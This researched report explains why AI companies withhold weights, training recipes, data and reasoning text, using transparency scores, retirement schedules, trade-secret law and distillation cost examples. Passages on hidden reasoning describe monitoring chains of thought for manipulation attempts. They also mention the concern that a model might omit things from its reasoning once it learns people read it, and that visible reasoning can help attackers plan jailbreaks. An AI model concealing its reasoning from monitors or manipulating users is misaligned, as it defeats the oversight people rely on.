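# Why AI developers withhold model internals, and whether older models should be released later

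## What a developer can disclose about a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies sell access to such models over the internet. A customer sends a request to the company's computers and receives an answer, but the company keeps the model and most details of its design and training private. Companies argue that competitors would profit from the information and that some people could do harm with their own copy of a model. Either reason may weaken as a model ages and better ones replace it, which raises the question of whether developers should release their older models. Other developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, already let anyone download many of their models.

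"Publishing a model" can mean different things, because building one produces a series of items, and a developer can release some and keep others. The easiest way to see them is to follow one model from the start.

### From training data to hosted service

Developers begin by assembling training data. They crawl the web, license archives, reuse what customers have typed into earlier products, pay people to write new material, and generate more with existing models. Then they filter all of it. An outsider with a full account of this data could look for copyrighted or private material and check whether it contains questions from a public test, which would inflate the model's score on that test.

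The training recipe includes the proportions in which the developer mixes different kinds of data, the training methods and settings, and the computing power used. Training usually has a long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text (a "token", roughly a short word or part of one), and later stages that shape it into a useful assistant. Someone with the recipe, similar data and enough hardware could train a model of about the same ability. The total amount of computation alone gives a rough idea of what the model cost to train.

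Both stages train a network. The network's architecture is its design: how many layers it has, how large they are, and how they connect. The most quoted figure is the parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network. An outsider can use these facts to estimate what it takes to run the model, because the memory needed just to load it is the parameter count multiplied by the bytes per parameter. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters take 405 gigabytes at one byte each, or 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes. The architecture alone cannot answer questions, because it does not include the parameter values learned in training.

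A model's weights are the values it learns in training. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the network predicts well, and producing them accounts for nearly all of the project's expense. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it and train it further, for instance to make it good at law or to remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. The weights explain very little by themselves. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run an index of open AI systems, call them "the most inscrutable component".

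When a model processes an input, its layers compute intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, activations change with the input and are lost unless someone records them. Researchers who can record them can try to find out which parts of the network produce a given behaviour. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token, and most methods of estimating its confidence need these probabilities. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model is in its first answer. Asking the model to state its confidence in words is a poor replacement, because nothing guarantees that the stated number matches the computed one.

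Many current models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Users who see this reasoning text can check it for mistakes, but rivals can also use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Before launch, the developer tests the model's abilities and dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons. Publishing the results lets customers compare products and outsiders judge risks, without letting anyone rebuild the model. If the developer also publishes the test code and prompts, outsiders can repeat the tests.

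Finally, the company combines the model with other components in a service. These include hidden instructions that precede each user's request (the "system prompt"), filters, web search, and sometimes a second model. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a researcher who finds some behaviour in such a product cannot tell which component caused it. Publishing the system prompt and a description of the filters would let outsiders separate some of these causes.

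### Disclosure one item at a time

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of what a developer might reveal. It scores 13 companies on 100 disclosures, of which 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use after release. Open weights are one of the 100 items. Others include a detailed description of the architecture, the size of the dataset, the computation used in the final training run, the system prompt and the intermediate tokens (the reasoning text).

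Companies disclose different combinations of this information. When Alibaba launched its largest model in September 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* stated that the model had over a trillion parameters, had trained on 36 trillion tokens, and used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Alibaba did not release the weights, and offered access only through a chat page and a paid service for programmers. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave test scores but omitted even the model's size. It is also common for companies to release weights but disclose little else. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, yet they scored 32 and 26 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's online summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The summary also lists six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) that earned no points for basic information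 about the model, such as its size and architecture.

A developer can even release only part of a single item. Alibaba released weights for a later flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the downloadable version handles only text and accepts shorter inputs than the hosted version, which also takes images and video.

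The items depend on one another only where weights are involved. Weights are useless without the architecture, so a developer who publishes usable weights must also publish it. Anyone who runs the model can then record its activations, output probabilities and reasoning text, which make up most of the later items. Publishing the weights does not disclose the training data or the training recipe.

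Companies can also stop disclosing information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, partly because the index replaced many of its questions and made several harder. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies no longer disclosed what they had before. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the group, published its training computation and energy use for 2024 but not for 2025.

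### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

Hosted access means using a model on its provider's servers without receiving the weights. The provider can monitor customers' use, limit it, and cut off those who misuse the service. It also decides what the access includes and can change this later. OpenAI long let customers fine-tune some hosted models (train them a little further on their own examples), but it will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on January 6, 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* reports that the company made a smaller cut in the October 2026 version of its programming interface, removing the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next token.

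For researchers, the main problem with hosted access is that a model may change while keeping the same name. Michaelov and colleagues cite other researchers' test of whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Scores shifted by as much as 60% between versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can rerun the comparison.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users have a fixed copy that they can study from the inside and keep running without anyone's permission. The developer can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats it as a defining feature of such releases that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has released. This gives an unsure company a reason to wait, and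 it is also why a model's age matters to the argument.

Someone who is allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, stored at one byte per weight, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Renting the hardware costs less at first, and small models can run on a laptop. But when the largest models are released openly, the weights are usable mainly by companies, well-funded laboratories and hosting firms, which then sell access to everyone else.

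Many people call any downloadable model "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises this usage for overstating how much developers reveal. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source for ordinary software, has also written one for AI. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

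Under the open-source definition, a developer that cannot share some of its training data can instead provide a complete description of it, including where it came from and how the developer selected it. This requirement is often misreported. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, describes the training data itself as a key element of the definition, and notes doubts about whether anyone could distribute such enormous datasets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes continuing disagreement over which components an open-source release must contain. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld grade each system on 15 features instead of classifying it as open or not. On their scale Llama, which Meta markets as open source, is open in little except its weights, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, ranks near the top.

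### Training data in the download record

The gap between open weights and open source has widened in practice. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from the internal logs of Hugging Face, the main website where developers post models for download. The data run from June 2020 to August 2025 and cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, counting at most one download per user per day and excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads.

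There is no automatic record of whether a model's training data is public, so people had to check. The team took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, a total of 2,875 models that account for 49.6% of downloads. Paid annotators with a technical background read the model pages and papers and sorted each model into one of four groups: no information about the data, a general description only, a detailed list of data that is not public, or a list of named, public datasets. Only models in the last group count towards the headline figure.

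| Share of downloads | To end of 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The study's text gives the last figure in the top row as 39%. In 2025, for the first time, models without disclosed data had more downloads than models with it.

The annotators were instructed to judge an adapted model only by the data added during adaptation, which complicates this finding. If somebody compresses a model with public training data so that it needs less memory, and mentions no further data, the copy counts as "not disclosed". Compressed copies made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025 and practically none before 2023, so even if every one were a mislabelled copy of a well-documented model, they would explain only about 12 of the 40 points. The rule can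 also overstate disclosure, since a model fine-tuned on a public dataset counts as disclosed even when the original developer kept its own data secret.

A person who downloads a popular model today is about half as likely as in 2022 to be able to find out what went into it. This does not show that the same developers became more secretive, though some may have, because the kind of model people download has also changed. Small text-analysis models such as Google's BERT, whose data was mostly public, dominated the early years, and large text generators have taken a growing share since. The logs cover only models whose developers published the weights, not those available only as a hosted service.

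### The life of a commercial model

Developers usually withdraw a hosted model within a few years of launch. Anthropic uses four terms for a model's status. An "active" model has full support. A "legacy" model gets no more updates. A "deprecated" model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and set a withdrawal date. A "retired" model no longer answers requests. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It gave notice on April 14, 2026 for the version of Claude Opus 4 dated May 14, 2025, and took that version offline on June 15, 2026.

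OpenAI classifies its models as active, deprecated or shutdown, and its standard minimum notice for generally available models is six months. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and stops accepting new users for the model a month before that date.

None of these schemes includes a term for a model that remains available after a better one replaces it. This report calls such a model "superseded". This phase can be long. GPT-5 superseded OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it running for programmers who reach it through their own software. It did not notify those programmers of a shutdown until October 14, when it set the date for January 14, 2027. As of December 2026, they can still use GPT-4o as before. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a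 model after its shutdown, so GPT-4o may remain in use even then. Timetables can also vary by platform, as they do for Anthropic's models, which follow different ones on Amazon's and Google's platforms than on Anthropic's own.

A company can retire a model without deleting it by keeping the weights in storage. This is called preservation, and Anthropic has committed to it.

An "older" model can be superseded, deprecated or retired. A superseded model may still have many paying customers. A deprecated one has customers who are looking for a replacement. A retired one normally earns nothing, although its successor may still use the methods behind it.

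## The reasons developers give for secrecy

Companies that cite competition and safety rarely say which reason applies to which item, or for how long. The best-known case is OpenAI, which cited both when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. That case is unusual because a senior person at the company publicly explained how much each reason counted.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains in one sentence why it withholds details of the model. It cites "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models as reasons for giving no further details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training computation, dataset construction, training method, "or similar". The report describes the model only in very general terms, as a Transformer, the network design behind most language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in public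 and licensed data, then fine-tuned it using people's feedback on its answers.

The report gives much more detail about results, though OpenAI withheld some numbers there too. To test whether it could predict GPT-4's performance in advance, OpenAI trained a series of smaller models in the same way, using at most a thousandth of the computation, then fitted a curve to their scores and extended it to GPT-4. The prediction was accurate. But the published plot sets GPT-4's training computation at 1 and shows every other model's as a fraction of it, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much computation any of the models used.

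The sentence explaining the omissions gives both reasons for the list as a whole. It does not mention the weights, which OpenAI had kept private since GPT-3, according to a short history in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). The complaints in 2023 were mostly about missing information.

The day after GPT-4 launched, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told the technology news site The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for secrecy (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become a more salient reason, because models were becoming more powerful and at some point it would be quite easy to do great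 harm with one.

This argument is that each new model can do more and is therefore riskier to disclose. It does not imply that GPT-4 itself becomes more dangerous with age. Even when GPT-4 was new, Sutskever ranked safety as the less important reason for withholding its details.

Vincent also asked about a possible third motive, that describing training data may give evidence to copyright holders who want to sue the company. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. If fear of lawsuits played a part, it might not fade as the model became obsolete, because a copying claim does not depend on whether the model is still useful.

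Outside reactions were mostly negative. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI argued that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car with no experience of snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that a company has every right to keep such secrets, but asked how outside researchers could then suggest fixes. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to individual companies making these decisions. She wanted independent bodies to help judge which models are safe to release. Sutskever agreed that more people studying the models would be useful.

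OpenAI has kept up the practice, hence its zero for basic model information in the 2025 transparency index.

### Reasoning text

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users saw only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning as considerations in the decision to withhold the full reasoning.

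OpenAI wants to monitor the model's reasoning for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. That works only if the text is a fair record of how the model reached its answer. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning polite and within the rules, the warning signs might disappear from the text while the behaviour stayed. The company therefore does not train the reasoning in this way, so the raw text may contain things that OpenAI would never allow in an answer and does not want ordinary users to see. This is a sensible reason for keeping raw reasoning out of a consumer product, but a much weaker reason for keeping it from researchers who know that nobody has cleaned it up.

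OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. Willison (2024), a software developer, took it to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. He disliked the decision to hide the reasoning, partly because OpenAI charged programmers for the hidden tokens.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights that showed its reasoning in full. On January 31, several OpenAI leaders answered questions on Reddit, where chief executive Sam Altman promised "a much more helpful and detailed version" of the reasoning shown by OpenAI's models and credited R1 for the change. But chief product officer Kevin Weil wanted to balance what users would like against the need to protect the technology from competitors who might reverse engineer it, according to The Decoder's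 *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*.

OpenAI then gave its o3-mini model fuller summaries. It told TechRadar, in *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, that the raw text remained hidden because it is "hard to understand", and that an extra step removes unsafe content, simplifies complicated ideas and translates the text for people who do not speak English. In this February explanation, OpenAI did not mention competition, which Weil had just named as the constraint. The company had not necessarily changed its mind, but anyone who read only this explanation would have misunderstood why the text was hidden.

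Competition can also be a reason to show more. In March 2025 Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that OpenAI had "good reasons" for hiding its models' reasoning, but that doing so had left room for DeepSeek to go viral. Many people who tried DeepSeek's R1 had never watched a model reason before.

Anthropic at first took the opposite approach. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed the model's reasoning, but called this a research preview and listed several drawbacks. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises them: the text lacks the assistant's usual personality, may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and can reveal flaws to attackers. Anthropic explained that attackers might use the reasoning to plan better "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It also raised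 a concern, which it called much more speculative, that a model might start to reason less predictably or leave things out if it learned in training that people would read its reasoning. The company expected these problems to be worse in more capable models.

Anthropic's later models show less of their reasoning. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave programmers a summary of the reasoning, which it said provided the full benefit "while preventing misuse". From Claude 5 on, it sends no reasoning text unless the programmer asks for a summary. This fits the company's prediction that the risks would grow with capability. But "misuse" could mean a criminal looking for a jailbreak or a rival company collecting training material, which are different reasons for secrecy.

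Google also replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries. Programmers who had been using the reasoning to find faults in their own products complained loudly. VentureBeat reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. A reply in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, mentions another new feature, which lets a programmer's software store an encrypted version of the reasoning and pass it back to the model later in a conversation. The model can then continue from its earlier reasoning, but the programmer cannot read it. A cosmetic change would not require encryption, so Google probably had a further reason for keeping the reasoning private.

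Most outsiders assume that distillation is the reason for the secrecy. In *What I learned this week*, his notes from April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats hidden reasoning simply as the laboratories' response to distillation. Weil's remark supports this explanation for OpenAI, and the explanation is a reasonable guess for Anthropic and Google.

### Research papers

Companies can also withhold research findings. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former staff told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked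 others that contained sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons in which it did badly against competitors.

These are staff recollections, and the company may describe its policy differently. If the staff are right, "competition" covers two different concerns. A paper that explains how Gemini works might help a rival build something similar, but withholding one in which Gemini loses to another model protects only Google's reputation, because a rival could learn nothing from it about how to build a model.

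Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian company Iris.ai, gave The Next Web an example of what might be lost under such rules. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and biologists everywhere now use it. She doubted that DeepMind would release such an important project as readily today.

Companies tend to publish their interpretability research but not the model they studied. Researchers in this field try to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, which only the developer of a closed model can record. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers identified millions of patterns of activation inside Claude 3 Sonnet that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They explain that the model is proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons, so they do not report its size and leave the units off some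 plots. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 in the same year. It released its code and the tools it had trained on the activations of GPT-2, a much older model with public weights, so outsiders could try the method on GPT-2 but could not check OpenAI's findings on GPT-4.

### Matching the reasons to the items

The safety argument for secrecy applies most strongly to model weights. As Björkegren summarises it, people can customise an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot fix flaws in copies it does not control. But competition would also be enough to explain the decision to withhold weights, because a rival who had them could sell the model without having paid to train it. A company with either motive would keep its weights private, so outsiders cannot infer its motive from that decision.

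The parameter count is a better test of the safety argument for secrecy, because nobody can use the number itself to cause harm. The best safety argument for hiding it is indirect. Other developers can learn what has worked from facts about size, computation and data, so more of them reach a dangerous level of ability sooner, and some may be less careful. This is a real concern for a complete training recipe, which would save a competent team a lot of expensive trial and error, but a weak one for a single figure. The argument also applies only while rivals are catching up, so in practice it would expire at about the same time as the commercial reason. A company can also disclose a model's size without releasing its weights, as Alibaba did when it gave the rough size of Qwen3-Max.

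Safety is mostly a reason to disclose training data. Schmidt complained that secrecy about the data made GPT-4 harder to use safely. There are exceptions, such as private information about people or technical material on weapons, but a developer could leave these out and describe the rest. Competition and the fear of lawsuits explain the secrecy better than safety does.

Reasoning text is the hardest item to judge because both reasons for withholding it are specific and plausible. Rivals can use it to train their own models, which is called distillation, and attackers can study it. These reasons lead to different policies. A company worried only about attackers could offer the raw text to other companies under contract, but a company worried about distillation would be most reluctant to give it to those customers.

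### Safety as cover for commercial motives

Critics have long suspected that developers cite safety to make a business decision sound better. OpenAI's history gives them some evidence. When founded in 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish their code and to share any patents with the world. It released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1. From GPT-3 on, the first model it sold access to, it kept the weights private. Björkegren reports the observation that the industry became secretive at the same time as models became economically useful, and that secrecy might let their creators keep more of the value.

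The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because the same improvement that makes people willing to pay for a model also makes it more useful to criminals. An honest company and a cynical one would therefore both have closed their models at about the same point. Sutskever's interview is also evidence against the idea that safety was a cover story, since he openly told a journalist that competition mattered more.

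A more informative test would be what a company does when its commercial position changes but its models stay as dangerous as before. R1 came close to providing this test. During the Reddit session in January 2025, a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman answered that this was under discussion and added, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* (Sherrer, 2025) reproduces his full reply, which is more cautious than the famous phrase. He said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the subject was not the company's highest priority. He thought OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy", which could describe many different policies.

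Neither Altman nor Weil, who also replied, mentioned safety. In the same session, Altman predicted that OpenAI would have a smaller lead over its competitors than in earlier years. Industry insiders interviewed by Fortune (2025) explained his change of position in commercial terms, saying that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models and that a company with a shrinking lead found it harder to defend keeping everything closed.

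R1 also weakened the safety reason for secrecy, so this evidence supports the critics less than it appears to. Once a strong model is free to download, releasing a similar one adds less danger, because anyone who wants to do harm already has a substitute. Altman made a version of this argument to Stratechery in March. He said the technology was going to spread everywhere and it hardly mattered whether OpenAI's model or somebody else's did something bad, though he still expected that there could be big risks in future. Someone who cared only about profit could have changed their mind that January, but so could someone who cared only about safety.

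Less than two years before Altman's remark, Sutskever had told The Verge almost the opposite. Asked why OpenAI had stopped sharing its research, he said of its earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He also expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. He may yet be right about the danger, but no such consensus has formed. By January 2026, Björkegren was describing powerful open models as a standard part of the market, with Google and OpenAI among the companies releasing them. A poll had also found AI experts split on whether to ban future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

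Developers probably hold both reasons sincerely, though the weight of each varies by item. This makes it hard to tell when a secret should end. If a company gives two reasons for a whole list of omissions, it can keep an item private after one reason has expired by citing the other, even if the other never applied to that item.

### How long the secrecy should last

Few of these statements contain anything about an end.

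| Statement | What it implies about an end |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 report, March 2023 (OpenAI) | No date. OpenAI planned to show more details to selected outsiders, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. |
| Sutskever, March 2023 (Vincent) | No date. He expected the safety reason to become stronger. |
| o1's hidden reasoning, September 2024 (OpenAI) | No date. |
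| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible reasoning, February 2025 (Anthropic) | Anthropic would weigh the question again for future releases. |
| Gemini's hidden reasoning (*Massive Regression*) | In the long term, raw reasoning might become a "critical requirement" for all AI systems. |
| Google DeepMind's papers, April 2025 (ITdaily) | Up to six months for some papers, and no end for those it blocks. |

Only DeepMind's reported embargo has a set length, six months, which suggests that managers there thought some findings would lose most of their competitive value in that time. They evidently did not think this about every finding, since they also blocked some papers completely. The embargo applies to research papers, and a method in a paper may lose its value much faster than the weights of a model that customers still pay for.

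The other statements are about new models. Anthropic's promise to reconsider applied to future releases, and Sutskever's prediction was about more powerful systems. None of them covers what should happen to a model's details after its successors have surpassed it.

OpenAI once treated a safety reason as temporary. In 2019 it announced GPT-2 but at first released only a smaller, weaker version, because it worried about uses such as influence campaigns. It published the full model later. In the Stratechery interview, Altman said that the model was probably completely safe, but that OpenAI had not known this at the time. He regretted some of the company's language and thought it fair to call OpenAI too conservative in the past, though he still defended being a little conservative "when you don't know". Tests and experience gradually resolve that kind of uncertainty. But if a company already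 knows that a model is dangerous, waiting helps only if something else changes, such as defences improving or equally capable substitutes becoming available.

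## What a competitor gains from each secret

A rival that learns one of a developer's secrets can skip the work that produced it. That work is research for most secrets, but for a model's weights it is nearly the whole project. A secret is worth less if the rival could get the same thing from its own staff, a published paper or somebody else's model.

### Design, recipe and data

Developers usually choose an architecture by training small models with many different designs. They keep the few changes that help, then find that some of these stop helping in larger models. A competitor who knows the final design can copy it without repeating those experiments. Z.AI, a Chinese developer also called Zhipu, released a model with 750 billion parameters in November 2026. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip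 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If so, a competitor with the design could match those larger models using well under half the memory.

The parameter count alone is much less useful to a competitor. A rival can use it to estimate what the model costs to run, and so how far the owner could cut prices before losing money on each request, but it doesn't help the rival train a model of that size.

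The training recipe can save a competitor more than the architecture can, because mistakes at full scale are expensive. A training run can fail after several weeks, or produce a mediocre model because the data was in the wrong proportions. Much of the recipe's value comes from knowing what failed, which an outsider cannot work out from the finished model. A rival with a list of the training data's sources would know what to crawl or license, and one with the actual files could reuse examples that experts were paid to write. The system prompt is probably worth the least, since a competent team can write its own in a few days.

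These secrets are useful mainly to companies that could almost have developed them on their own. A recipe for a leading model does not help a firm that lacks the thousands of chips needed to use it. The rivals developers worry about here are the few other large laboratories.

### Weights

Weights are the finished product, so a competitor who has them can rent chips and sell the same service within days. The competitor can also distill the model much more thoroughly. A hosted model normally returns only the token it picked at each step, but someone who runs the weights can also see the probability of every other token, of which there may be 100,000. A student model trained on all these probabilities gets more information from each step than one trained only on the chosen token. The competitor also pays no fee per answer and has no account that the provider can close.

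A company that stole weights would have trouble selling the model openly in a country where the owner could sue. But if the developer releases the weights, any hosting firm can offer the model at once and compete on price, unless the licence forbids it.

### Answers and reasoning text

A competitor without the weights can still buy a model's answers and train its own model on them. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so it learns a method best from text that works through it. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, and a model trained on thousands of such answers learns little about how to solve the next problem. The reasoning behind an answer may run to thousands of tokens, including a mistake and its correction, and the competitor's model can be trained on every step.

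Rivals seem to think that training on a model's reasoning works better than training on its answers alone. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Joachim Schaeffer, a researcher in the MATS training programme, told The Stack that it would be a big deal if any laboratory could train on the raw reasoning of the leading models.

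Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, whose raw reasoning was never public. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and further trained one of Alibaba's open-weight models on them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times, describes this and several similar projects. Competitors can also use a model to grade answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers against a set of criteria, which supplies the scores a developer needs for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results).

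In distillation, a student model learns mainly the skills that its examples cover, and it must already be capable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation helps mostly with the later stages of training, and that the long first stage still takes a lot of computing power.

### A worked example

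Suppose Company A sells access to a model and Company B wants to compete with it. The figures below are invented and leave out the cost of running the service.

| Company B's costs, in millions of dollars (invented) | Training from scratch | Distilling from hosted outputs | Starting from released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| First stage of training | 100 | 40 | 0 |
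| Examples for the later stages | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Later stages of training | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 220 | 90 | 5 |

If B distils A's model, it trains a smaller network, which makes the experiments and the first stage cheaper. It then buys 10 million answers from A, each 2,000 tokens long, for a total of 20 billion tokens. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the price of output from Anthropic's Fable model as $50 per million tokens. At that price, the answers cost $1 million. They replace examples that B would otherwise have paid people $30 million to write. B's model is then good at whatever B asked about and weaker at other things. If A releases its weights, B has A's model itself and spends $5 million adapting it.

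Distilling saves B $130 million. Of that, $100 million comes from building a smaller network, which is good enough only because B trains it on A's answers. B saves even more by starting from a third company's open-weight model. The first stage then costs nothing, the experiments might cost $5 million, and the total falls to $15 million.

Now suppose B has A's recipe but not its weights. B's experiments might cost $10 million instead of $80 million, for a total of $150 million. In this example, the recipe is worth $70 million to B and the weights are worth $215 million.

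The difference affects prices. If A also spent $220 million and each company sells 22 trillion tokens over the life of its model, A must add $10 to the price of every million tokens to recover its training costs, while B, with the weights, must add about 23 cents. If A had released the weights to everyone, B would soon lose this advantage because other firms could charge just as little.

### Trade secrets and patents

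Developers protect most of these items as trade secrets. In the United States, the main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. To qualify, information must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Its owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union applies a similar test. Unpublished weights and recipes easily qualify while a model is new.

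The owner does not have to register anything, and the protection lasts as long as the information meets the test. Because potential value counts, a company can keep protecting the recipe of a withdrawn model if a successor still uses part of it.

Publishing a trade secret permanently ends its protection. A developer that posts its weights for download can still protect its training data and recipe, except for anything people can work out from the weights. Its control over the weights then depends on the licence, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers numbers that a training program produced.

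Trade secret law prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. It expressly allows a rival to discover the secret independently or to reverse engineer a product, which means studying it to work out how it was made.

A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, even if they came up with it on their own, normally for 20 years from the application date. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the patent office publishes the description. Anyone may use the invention once the patent expires. Google obtained a patent on the Transformer, which its researchers also described in a 2017 paper.

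Patents are a poor fit for much of what AI developers keep private. They cover inventions such as a training method, and a set of weights is hard to describe as an invention. A patent on a training method is also hard to enforce, because the holder cannot see how a rival trained a closed model. A developer that patented its method might only teach it to competitors, who would then use it in private. Most developers prefer secrecy, so the public never gets the disclosure that a patent would have guaranteed. Trade-secret law sets no date after which a company must explain an old model.

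### Staff, leaks and rediscovery

Employees who know a recipe can take jobs with competitors. Trade-secret law forbids them from taking files or passing on specific secrets, but they may use their general skill and experience, and the distinction is hard to enforce. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Several of Anthropic's founders worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before leaving to start the company. Copying documents is a far clearer offence. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about Google's computing systems for AI.

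Other details leak to the press. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a long account of GPT-4's design, describing it as a mixture-of-experts network with about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has never confirmed the account. A competitor has to guess which parts are right, so an unconfirmed leak is less useful than official disclosure.

Weights leak less often, but a leak exposes the whole model. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He was relaxed about it and said the company had made good progress since. He might have reacted differently if the leaked model had been Mistral's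 newest.

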